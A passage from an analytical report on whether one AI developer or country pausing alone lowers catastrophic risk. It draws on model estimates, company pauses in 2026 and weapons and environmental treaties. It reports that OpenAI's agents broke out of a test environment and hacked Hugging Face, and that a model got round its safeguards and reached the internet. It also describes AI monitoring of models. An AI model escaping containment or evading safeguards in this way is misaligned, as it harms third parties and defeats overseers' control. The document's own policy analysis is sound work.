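The result also depends on Gan's assumption that the danger from both countries ends when the first one finishes, for example because the winner uses its AI to stop the other side's programme. If the follower carries on to the end instead, the risk is 99% when both race and 94% after the leader's pause. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a risk of 79% in that case, compared with 7% under Gan's assumption. The follower's own care then has a large effect on the risk. After the leader's pause, the risk would be 62% rather than 94% if the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader does at full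 speed, and 47% if it kept its slower learning but adopted half of the leader's safety progress.

A mutual pause can last longer than a unilateral one. If the leader pauses alone, the follower overtakes it after 12 months. Two countries that both pause can wait 36 months, which lowers the risk to 2.3% if the first arrival ends the danger.

All these percentages assume a 75% risk from the leader's own development at full speed. Gan also uses a figure of 25%, which he calls a cautious lower case, and notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10%. With the 25% figure, the risk from a race between the two countries is 28%, so a pause could lower it by at most 28 percentage points. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the risk from the race is 87%, and the best unilateral pause lowers it to 49%.

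### Domestic rules that slow the leader too late

A government can also restrain its own companies without a full pause, and Gan does find that some of these policies backfire. A monthly risk ceiling makes companies slow down just enough to keep the current risk below a limit. A research-model lag restricts them to older models for help with their research. If the leader had no rival, the ceiling would cut its risk from 75% to 65%, and the lag would cut it to 68%. But both rules raise the total risk when a follower is also racing.

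| Policy in the leading country | Risk from leader | Risk from follower | Total | Total if both countries run to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 67% | 13% | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 19% | 10% | 29% | 94% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 53% | 18% | 71% | 96% |
| 5% of compute to research, 25% to safety | 11% | 31% | 41% | 86% |
| 0.85% to research, 25% to safety | 4% | 64% | 67% | 67% |
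| Monthly risk ceiling | 49% | 47% | 97% | 99% |
| Research-model lag | 51% | 36% | 87% | 97% |

(Some totals differ by a point from the sum of their parts because of rounding.)

The ceiling and the lag have little effect early on, when the danger is low, and slow the leader most near the end. The leader then spends longer at the most dangerous levels, which gives the follower time to reach them too. Fixed compute shares spread the delay over the whole period, so the follower is still some way behind when the leader finishes. But a leader with a fixed share can still go too slowly. At 0.85%, the smallest research share that keeps it ahead, its own development is very safe, but the follower has almost four years to cause a catastrophe.

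These rankings also depend on the assumption about the first arrival. If both countries run to the end, the risk ceiling is no worse than a race, because the race already carries a 99% risk. The slowest policy in the table then becomes the safest. So a government that doubts it could stop its rival after winning has less reason to fear that slowing down will backfire, though it faces a higher risk whatever it does.

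### The case for stopping anyway

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, wants everyone to pause, but she also thinks a unilateral pause would be safer than none. She argues that if America stopped, its competitors would have no American frontier research to follow and would take longer to make the discoveries themselves. She adds that every developer has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do. She was speaking for herself, not her organisation, about a unilateral pause.

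Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, disagreed with her in an online exchange. He argued that without a lasting agreement, an American slowdown would narrow the gap with China, leaving both countries less slack for safety work and making America less able to pause later, when a pause would matter most. He supports international agreements to reduce nuclear weapons, but would not want NATO to destroy all of its own while Russia and China kept theirs.

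Another participant suggested three ways in which Shulman could be wrong. The country that kept going might gain such a commanding lead that it had more slack than anyone before it. It might feel less need to hurry and pause too. Or it might slow down because it had relied on copying the leader's models and smuggling in the leader's chips. Shulman thought the first two unlikely. He agreed that the third was partly right, but said that the gap would still close and that most of the slowing would come early, when it matters less.

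Gan's equations partly support Elmore if the leader stops for good. Because copying fades as the gap closes, most of the slowing comes later. In his main case, where the follower depends heavily on copying, a permanent halt at the start of the takeoff period would leave a risk of about 63%, compared with 80% in a race. The country that takes over the lead is worse at safety research, but it moves so slowly that it has more time to learn. The risk is still much lower with a temporary 12-month pause, at 29%.

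A halt by the leader can increase the risk if the follower doesn't depend on the leader's research. Suppose the follower stays six months behind entirely through its own research and still learns about safety half as fast as the leader. By the same equations, the risk would be about 79% if both raced and 88% if the leader stopped for good. If this independent follower were as good at safety research as the leader, a permanent halt would instead lower the risk from about 77% to 56%. Elmore's argument therefore holds only if followers depend on the leader or are about as careful as it is. Shulman's argument is strongest when followers are independent and less careful.

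Supporters of restraint also point out that the careful developer's own system may be unsafe. In Gan's race, the leader causes 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk even though it is better at safety, because it reaches the dangerous levels first. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a broader version of this argument about countries. America could lose a race to China, the race could start a war, or the winner could lose control of the AI. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, and they want America to improve safety alone and with others, partly to avoid provoking a race that has not fully begun. If they are right about China, models in which the rival always develops AI as fast as it can overstate the risk to America of holding back.

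Careful parties that restrain themselves may also set an example that makes a wider agreement easier to reach. Elmore argues that what is realistic depends partly on what the public says is realistic, so campaigners who call a moratorium impossible help to make it so. Shulman answers that campaigners should also consider what happens if they win the first step but never get the treaty, and should be wary of a step that makes failure much worse and success only slightly more likely.

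By Gan's figures, a risk ceiling raises the risk from 80% to 97% if no treaty follows, while a 24-month mutual pause would lower it to 7%. If there were otherwise no chance of a treaty, the ceiling would have to create about a 19% chance of one to pass his test. The 12-month pause with safety research passes without any treaty because it lowers the risk by itself.

### Whether to save the lead for later

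Shulman's worry about being unable to pause later implies that a leader should save its lead until the danger is greatest. Bostrom (2026) reaches a similar view of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, should arrive if only the interests of people alive today count. Since they will all die eventually without it, he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition and concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He also warns that people may decide an early pause was pointless and then refuse a later one that would have helped.

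Bostrom does not consider how best to minimise the risk to humanity as a whole, so his paper does not show that developing AI quickly is right all things considered. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. But someone who rejects Bostrom's ethical starting point could still accept his advice to pause late.

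Gan's results support that advice only when progress is slow. If the takeoff period lasts 18 months, a unilateral pause does the most good at the start, because the leader can apply what it learns during the pause to every later stage. If it lasts 36 months, the best pause starts in month 14.8. Neither result covers whether a company should pause before the takeoff period begins, which is the pause Shulman mainly objects to.

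### How much less careful are the others?

Nobody has measured the difference in care on which the backfire argument depends. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate, but this is not an estimate of China's performance. Safety tests of released models measure how often a model misbehaves under particular conditions, but not how much risk its developer would accept to stay ahead or how safe its next model will be.

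A's halt would backfire only if B were dangerous enough to outweigh the benefit of the extra safety research done during the delay. In Gan's main case, each month of ordinary safety research cuts later danger by about 8%. If developers share what they learn and B passes through the same stages as A three months later, the extra research would cut the danger by 23%, so B would have to be more than 1.3 times as dangerous as A at the same level of safety knowledge. If A and B both stopped and C arrived nine months later than A would have, C would have to be about 2.2 times as dangerous as A. The shorter the delay, the smaller the difference in care that would cancel its benefit. If B ignored the safety research done during the delay, A's halt would backfire even if B were only slightly less careful than A.

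What companies say about risk is weak evidence of how careful they are, because a company can worry sincerely about AI and still fail to control it. The head of OpenAI, for example, backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but the company's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

A developer may also become more or less careful as its position in the race changes. In *Racing to the Precipice*, every team has the same values, and the leader takes fewer precautions only because its rival is close. A company that looks careful with a comfortable lead might be less careful without one, and a careless follower might slow down once it was well ahead. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI took its place, OpenAI's record as a close competitor would be an imperfect guide to how it would then behave.

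## What have rivals done when an AI developer held back?

If one developer stops alone, the effect on safety depends on how its rivals respond, which the models above have to assume. Since 2023, AI companies have several times delayed a release or a training run, or declined to delay one, and these cases provide some evidence for checking the assumptions. Most of them date from 2026 and involve only Anthropic and OpenAI.

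### The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Elon Musk. They called for a six-month pause that covered every important developer and that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories did not act quickly.

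No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4, and presented it in December. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July. Musk, who had registered a new AI company in the month of the letter, introduced it as xAI in July and released its first chatbot in November. He had no frontier model to stop training, so a pause would hardly have slowed him and would have given xAI time to catch up.

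OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked, though not because of the letter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept improving GPT-4, and its rivals kept trying to match it. Outsiders can't tell a pause from an ordinary gap between two big training runs, which also makes the announcements of 2026 hard to judge.

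### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which deals with catastrophes such as thousands of deaths caused directly by an AI model. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter precautions for more dangerous models. Anthropic promised to stop scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not follow the safety procedures for the level they had reached. This promise did not depend on its rivals. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described this commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

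From the start, the promise allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state was scaling up AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. A revision in October 2024 broadened the exceptions by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

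On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that pausing while others continued would backfire, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the responsible ones could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes this passage and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

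*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes what replaced the promise. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards but turned some future ones, such as a demanding standard for protecting its models from theft, into recommendations for the whole industry. It now publishes reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of non-binding safety goals. It also promises to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. Anthropic's precautions used to depend on how dangerous its own models were, but some now depend on what other companies do.

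People who had relied on the old policy disagreed about whether Anthropic had broken its word. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant quoted an earlier essay on developers' commitments to delay if they lack the necessary safeguards. The essay contained no explicit promise to delay alone, but the participant thought it would be odd to assume an unstated exception for when others carried on. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi lists a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among those Anthropic abandoned. He reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change and was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments, thinks specific promises were a mistake and prefers aspirations.

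Anthropic's old policy may still have influenced a rival. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework in late 2023, a few months after the first version of Anthropic's policy, and also committed to pause development at a certain level of danger. The British government was urging developers to adopt such policies that autumn, so Anthropic was not the only influence. OpenAI acted on its commitment in August 2026, six months after Anthropic had given up its own.

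### Mythos

Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, which it finished early in 2026 and did not release until June. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post by a software developer, Anthropic announced in April that Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and an unauthorised group got access to it the same day. In October Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting from February to June.

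This was a delay in release, and a company can delay a release without slowing its research. Its staff can use the model to help build the next one while customers wait. Anthropic also had other models to sell, including Opus 4.7, which was on the market by May. The cost fell mainly on revenue and on the company's standing with customers. Withholding a model can slow followers too, because nobody can distil a model they can't query. (The intruders in April were an exception to this, if they had access for long enough.)

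Amodei has given the only public estimate of what was lost by waiting. Rivals plausibly narrowed the gap in those four months, but they would have been working on their next models whether or not Mythos was on sale.

### OpenAI's slowdown in August

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named. In response, OpenAI barred its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. On 7 August it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI halted all work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter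 security rules.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no date for resuming. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, and describes the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* reports that the company had paused training on Astra, but according to OpenAI, some of that training met the new rules and went ahead.

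OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a total, but it did say that its new monitoring, in which other AI systems watch a model's activity as it works, adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, a 20% overhead on all of a company's research would slow it by about 9%. Over a year, that is a delay of four or five weeks, more than twice the length of the pause. Much of OpenAI's research may not carry this overhead, but a permanent safeguard can still delay a developer more than a short, widely reported halt.

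Rivals did not stop while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, and Anthropic was moving quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had researchers inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credits most of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, so the speed-up is not evidence that Anthropic was responding to OpenAI's slowdown.

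OpenAI also slowed down in response to its own accident and written rule, and it had to secure its systems whatever its competitors did. In a post quoted in *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, Altman wrote at the time that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime". The company does not seem to have lost its place, since it was still roughly level with Anthropic in November.

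### The September essay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, but not all for the same thing. Musk first replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Anthropic had already done this with Mythos, and it would not slow the race to develop new capabilities inside the companies.

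Altman went further, writing that progress should be slower than it could be and that this would be worth the drawbacks, according to the Los Angeles Times. He promised that OpenAI would also let outside evaluators work inside the company. Smaller companies were less keen. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few powerful laboratories in one country would be setting limits for everybody.

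Amodei thinks rivals copy some of Anthropic's practices because those practices help it recruit. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes in his November essay that once a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company's influence, but OpenAI did adopt the evaluators within a day or so. Zvi reports that neither company has given evaluators the full employee access it promised, partly because each has trade secrets to protect.

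A practice of this kind requires a company to give up some secrecy and accept some inconvenience, but barely slows it down. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies see anything that would slow them down as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would like both to slow down but fears that the other will take advantage if it goes first. Yet OpenAI did go first twice. Later in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got round its safeguards and onto the internet. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, says that this pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company had not known whether other laboratories were following comparable standards. It does not say how long the pause lasted. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

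On the weekend of Amodei's essay, Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public. Anthropic went ahead with its own in November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Anthropic can spend that money on chips, so if safety was the real reason for OpenAI's delay, OpenAI's caution gave its closest rival an advantage. But at least one commenter suspected that financial trouble was behind OpenAI's August pause, and if OpenAI would have struggled to sell its shares anyway, it gave up less by waiting.

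### The White House Accord

On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives who lead or help lead Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including the heads of Microsoft and AMD. The accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding".

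The signatories agreed to four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* reproduces much of the wording. Each company is to

- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and keep them from hacking other systems;
- have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check it as well;
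- put a committee of independent directors in charge of the whole arrangement.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord does not limit how fast a company may train more capable models, and each company remains responsible for its own technology. It names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. The companies promise only to meet regularly and work out standards, which might one day become law.

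Outside evaluation was the first step of Amodei's plan. In under three weeks it went from one company's promise to a commitment by every leading American developer, including Meta and xAI, though the shared commitment is weaker and does not mention giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees. This step did not require any of the rivals to slow down. The accord did not include his second step, a joint limit on the rate of progress.

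### Moonshot removes hacking material

The Chinese developer Moonshot also removed material about cyberattacks from its training data that autumn, to make its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, less useful to criminals. The model was released on 23 October. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the removal lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on that test.

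Leaving the material out of training did not delay Moonshot, and the model did not suffer much in other areas, since it was still the best open-weight model in early December. The sacrifice may also be temporary, because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and anyone with the data and chips can train the model further, including on the material Moonshot left out. But the published weights also let outsiders run the hacking test and check the 81%, though not the 90.5%, without relying on the company. They have no comparable way to check a pause in training.

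The case suggests that some Chinese developers will make sacrifices for safety. But it is little evidence of whether one would accept a delay, which would weaken its whole product and not just a skill that few paying customers need.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic disclosed its next delay in an investor prospectus filed on 26 October. Among the risks to its business, the company mentioned that it had recently put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its models better against theft. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text.) Amodei announced the delay publicly on 30 November. Pretraining would start in January instead of November, at least six weeks late, and later still if safety work had not progressed enough. The delay was now meant to improve alignment as well as security. Unlike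 both of OpenAI's pauses, it was not a response to an incident.

Times Leader's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's argument that a six-week delay is substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. But the delay gains the world little time, because OpenAI is roughly level with Anthropic.

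The time Anthropic spends on preventing theft may also make up for part of the delay it causes. A rival that steals a model catches up at once, so preventing theft protects the company's lead as well as the public.

Anthropic added a rule that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait is mild. Its two major releases that autumn came 48 days apart, and at that rate the newest model would be off limits for such research about 29% of the time, while researchers could still use the previous one. In Gan's model, a longer lag of the same kind reduced the leader's own risk only slightly.

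OpenAI published its essay the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards so that careful companies would not fall behind, and for limits on how far AI may surpass people. They did not match Anthropic's delay or its 14-day rule.

### Unverifiable and well timed

*Same Song, New Ticker* argues against taking Anthropic's delay at face value. Nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see training begin. Anthropic itself decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as capabilities rather than safety. Amodei's essay names nobody who will check that staff respect the 14 days. Tech Trenches does accept that something in the schedule changed, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. OpenAI's August pause has no prospectus statement to support it, and Reuters got no answer when it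 asked when the two weeks had begun.

The other complaint is about motive. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026), described OpenAI's August announcement as the latest fashionable way for American AI companies to show off how capable their models are. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Amodei was asking for a slowdown when his company was winning and preparing to sell shares. A pause that keeps developers in their current order benefits the leader. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the company's delay.

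Tech Trenches lists Anthropic's warnings beside its product launches and financial filings and finds that they repeatedly fall close together, though it acknowledges that this doesn't prove intent. These events were so frequent that a warning could hardly have avoided falling near one. Between the September essay and the November one, Anthropic released models on 22 September and 9 November, filed its prospectus on 26 October and listed its shares on 19 November, so no day was more than 17 days from one of these events.

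Both companies respond that they have made sacrifices, and that nobody should have to take their word for it. Amodei writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and suggests that the embedded evaluators could check such promises in future. OpenAI responded by starting to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive.

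If Anthropic starts a training run six weeks late, the delay is real even if it was convenient for the company. Motive matters more for predicting whether a company would hold back when doing so was expensive, and no delay so far has clearly tested that.

### Did anyone follow?

There is no sign in any of these cases that a rival stopped training because another developer had stopped, though written policies did spread in 2023 and the use of outside evaluators in 2026. There is also no clear sign that rivals sped up to overtake a developer that had slowed down, which is the reaction critics of unilateral restraint fear most. That reaction would be hard to spot among companies that were already hurrying, and it would take time to appear. Models released in the weeks after a pause were mostly in training before it, so Opus 5.5 was not Anthropic's response to anything OpenAI did that September.

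None of the pauses gave rivals much reason to pause too. In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, one firm can get both to stop by stopping visibly and permanently. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause when it was over or nearly over, and Anthropic first disclosed its delay in the risk factors of a prospectus. Each company stopped part of its work for a matter of weeks and intended to resume, so a rival that learned of the pause had no reason to think the race had become less close.

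The Hugging Face hack pushed OpenAI to slow down and Amodei to write his essay, so the fact that one company became cautious after the other doesn't show that either influenced the other. Outsiders also know only about the delays that companies chose to announce.

Two companies that were nearly level with each other made all of the training pauses, which lasted weeks or an unstated time. The pauses are therefore poor evidence about a year-long halt, or about what a Chinese developer would do if every American one stopped. They show that companies will accept short delays without a guarantee from their rivals, at least after an accident or when the work protects them too. Better evidence would be a record of each developer's progress on a common measure before and after a rival's pause. OpenAI's perplexity figures could start such a record if Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers published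 theirs.

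## What happened under earlier treaties when states stayed out or cheated?

The pauses at AI companies lasted weeks, and no agreement bound their rivals. Treaties on weapons and pollution provide longer examples of partial restraint. Some have been in force for half a century while capable states stayed out or secretly broke them.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons. The decision was unilateral, according to the U.S. State Department's official history, since no other country had promised anything in return. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next three years, in front of American and foreign reporters. In April 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR, 2026),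 the convention has 189 members, which promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons and to destroy any they have. It has no inspectors to check that members comply.

The Soviet leadership had already decided to start a new biological weapons programme, which would use genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses better suited to military purposes than natural strains. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971. At its peak the programme employed between 25,000 and 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Biological Weapons*. The programme violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about 20 years. In 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that it had existed and ordered it to stop, though later Russian governments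 have denied that it existed.

American restraint does not seem to have caused the Soviet expansion. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West's, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, saw that weapons were the surest way to get money for it. But the restraint did not reassure anyone in Moscow. When a Soviet delegation toured a former American weapons laboratory in August 1972, its leader complained of the visit's "superficiality". The KGB told scientists in the Soviet programme that the Americans were still developing biological weapons. Proponents of the programme could claim that the American work had moved to universities and private companies, which a tour of one empty building could not disprove.

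The American government had also encouraged the suspicion by running a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s which falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a history by Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg. They call the campaign "a horrendous mistake".

Their history also describes American intelligence on the Soviet programme in the 1970s as meagre and often of dubious value. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The first major defection, by Vladimir Pasechnik, came in 1989, 17 years after the treaty was signed. Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) list him as the director of one of the programme's main institutes.

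The United States complied and the Soviet Union did not, which is the outcome that opponents of an AI treaty fear. But the United States lost little, because it still had nuclear weapons, its military had judged biological weapons to be of little use, and the Soviet Union never used its new weapons in a war. An AI developer that stops gives up far more, and a rival that continues in secret gains something it can use every day.

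The convention may also have restrained other countries. CBW Events (2026), a project that follows the negotiations, gives it much of the credit for biological weapons not spreading as widely as commentators had feared, though it acknowledges that many people call the convention weak. Its members have never managed to add inspections. A draft verification agreement collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it, and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, reports that talks in 2025 ended in procedural deadlock. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the group working on the problem was due to settle its recommendations at a session starting on 7 December 2026.

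### The Kyoto Protocol

Most of the world's emitters could ignore the Kyoto Protocol without cheating. Under the 1997 agreement, industrial countries accepted binding targets that would bring their emissions 5.2% below the 1990 level by 2012 (Felbermayr 2018). Developing countries, including China, had no targets. A few months before the final negotiations, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries in this way. The United States never ratified the protocol, refusing to hold back while its competitors carried on. The protocol took effect in 2005 only because Russia joined. Canada, which was far above its target, announced in 2011 that it was leaving.

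A climate treaty that binds only some countries can fail through carbon leakage. If emitting becomes expensive in one country, factories there lose business to factories elsewhere, where emissions then rise. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) looked for this in trade between pairs of countries by estimating how much carbon dioxide went into making each country's imports. It found that a binding target raised the carbon in a country's imports from countries without targets by about 8%. Emissions per dollar of those imports also rose by about 3%.

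An earlier paper, *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2012), reached a bleaker conclusion. It estimated that a Kyoto target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but did not lower its carbon footprint, which counts the emissions from everything its people consume, wherever it was made. On this estimate, the targets mainly changed where the emissions took place. Countries that accepted targets may have differed from the others in ways that affected their emissions anyway, so the paper used membership of the International Criminal Court as a stand-in for a general willingness to join treaties.

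Other evidence suggests that leakage is smaller. According to 2005 figures on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, Kyoto added 84 million tonnes to the carbon in committed countries' imports and took 34 million tonnes from their exports. The combined shift of 118 million tonnes was 0.6% of VoxEU's figure for world emissions, 19,500 million tonnes. *The effects of the Kyoto Protocol on the carbon trade balance*, a later study, puts leakage at slightly above 4% of the carbon dioxide in traded goods, and shows that the earlier results depend heavily on how Eastern Europe is treated. China also joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before most committed countries ratified Kyoto, and would have exported more to them anyway. Simulations of climate policies suggest that increases in foreign emissions cancel, on average, about 15% of a country's cuts at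 home, and most studies of the European Union's carbon market find no direct leakage.

Kyoto's larger weakness was probably how little it required of anyone. The economist Scott Barrett warned in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that the protocol might not reduce global emissions even if every member carried it out. Its negotiators had weakened it to persuade countries to join, and it gave members almost no reason to comply.

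If restricted AI work moved abroad at the rate emissions probably did under Kyoto, a pause would still stop most of it. But a pause may do worse than Kyoto. It would forbid frontier training outright, which would give developers a stronger reason to move than Kyoto's somewhat higher production costs gave companies. AI research that moves abroad may also go on with fewer precautions, while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it.

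### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, agreed ten years before Kyoto, dealt much better with countries that stayed out. It protects the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The treaty first required members to halve their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1999. Later amendments banned CFCs and dozens of related chemicals.

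Only 46 countries joined the Montreal Protocol at first, but they included all the major producers of the chemicals it controlled (Climate Leadership Council, *An International Climate Success Story*). It had 170 members by 2000 (DeSombre 2000, *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*), and every country had joined by 2009. Production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 98% since 1990, and the ozone layer is recovering.

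Trade restrictions were a large part of why the Montreal Protocol worked. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, which sets out the treaty's trade rules, members had to stop importing the original list of chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products that contained the chemicals and ban imports of those from non-members, consider a similar ban on products made with the chemicals but not containing them, and discourage sales of the technology for producing the chemicals. A non-member was exempt if it reported its data and the members agreed that it was meeting the same limits, so the restrictions targeted continued pollution rather than refusal to join.

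Barrett explains that outsiders could believe the threat of trade restrictions because members gained by imposing them. Without restrictions, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty. As membership grew, a country that stayed out lost more of its market, until it was better off joining. Developing countries had less reason to worry about ozone, and the original treaty did little for them. From 1990 the industrial countries paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and by 2006 their fund had raised $1.6 billion.

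In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated how much of the ozone layer would be lost in three cases. Barrett reproduces its figures:

| Year | Nobody acts | United States acts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| 2050 | 15.7% | 10.3% | 1.9% |
| 2100 | 50.0% | 49.0% | 1.2% |

If America had acted alone, it would have reduced ozone loss by a third in 2050 but by only one percentage point in 2100. Without controls, the ozone layer would have been losing about 0.7 percentage points a year between those dates, so one point amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. Even so, the agency estimated that the United States would gain $1,373 billion from acting alone, at a cost of $21 billion, which removed the usual argument against going first. An AI company or country that stops alone does not have such favorable terms, because it may fall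 behind its competitors.

Some producers broke the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFC-11. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the gas had been rising since about 2012, although no member country was reporting any production. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had largely fallen back. Detection took about six years, which was soon enough because ozone depletion builds up over decades.

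DeSombre warns in her subtitle that the Montreal experience was "Remarkably Particular". For example, chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas no safer product does the job of a more capable AI model. But just as countries outside the protocol wanted goods that its members made, most countries that want to build frontier AI need chips from a handful of suppliers.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

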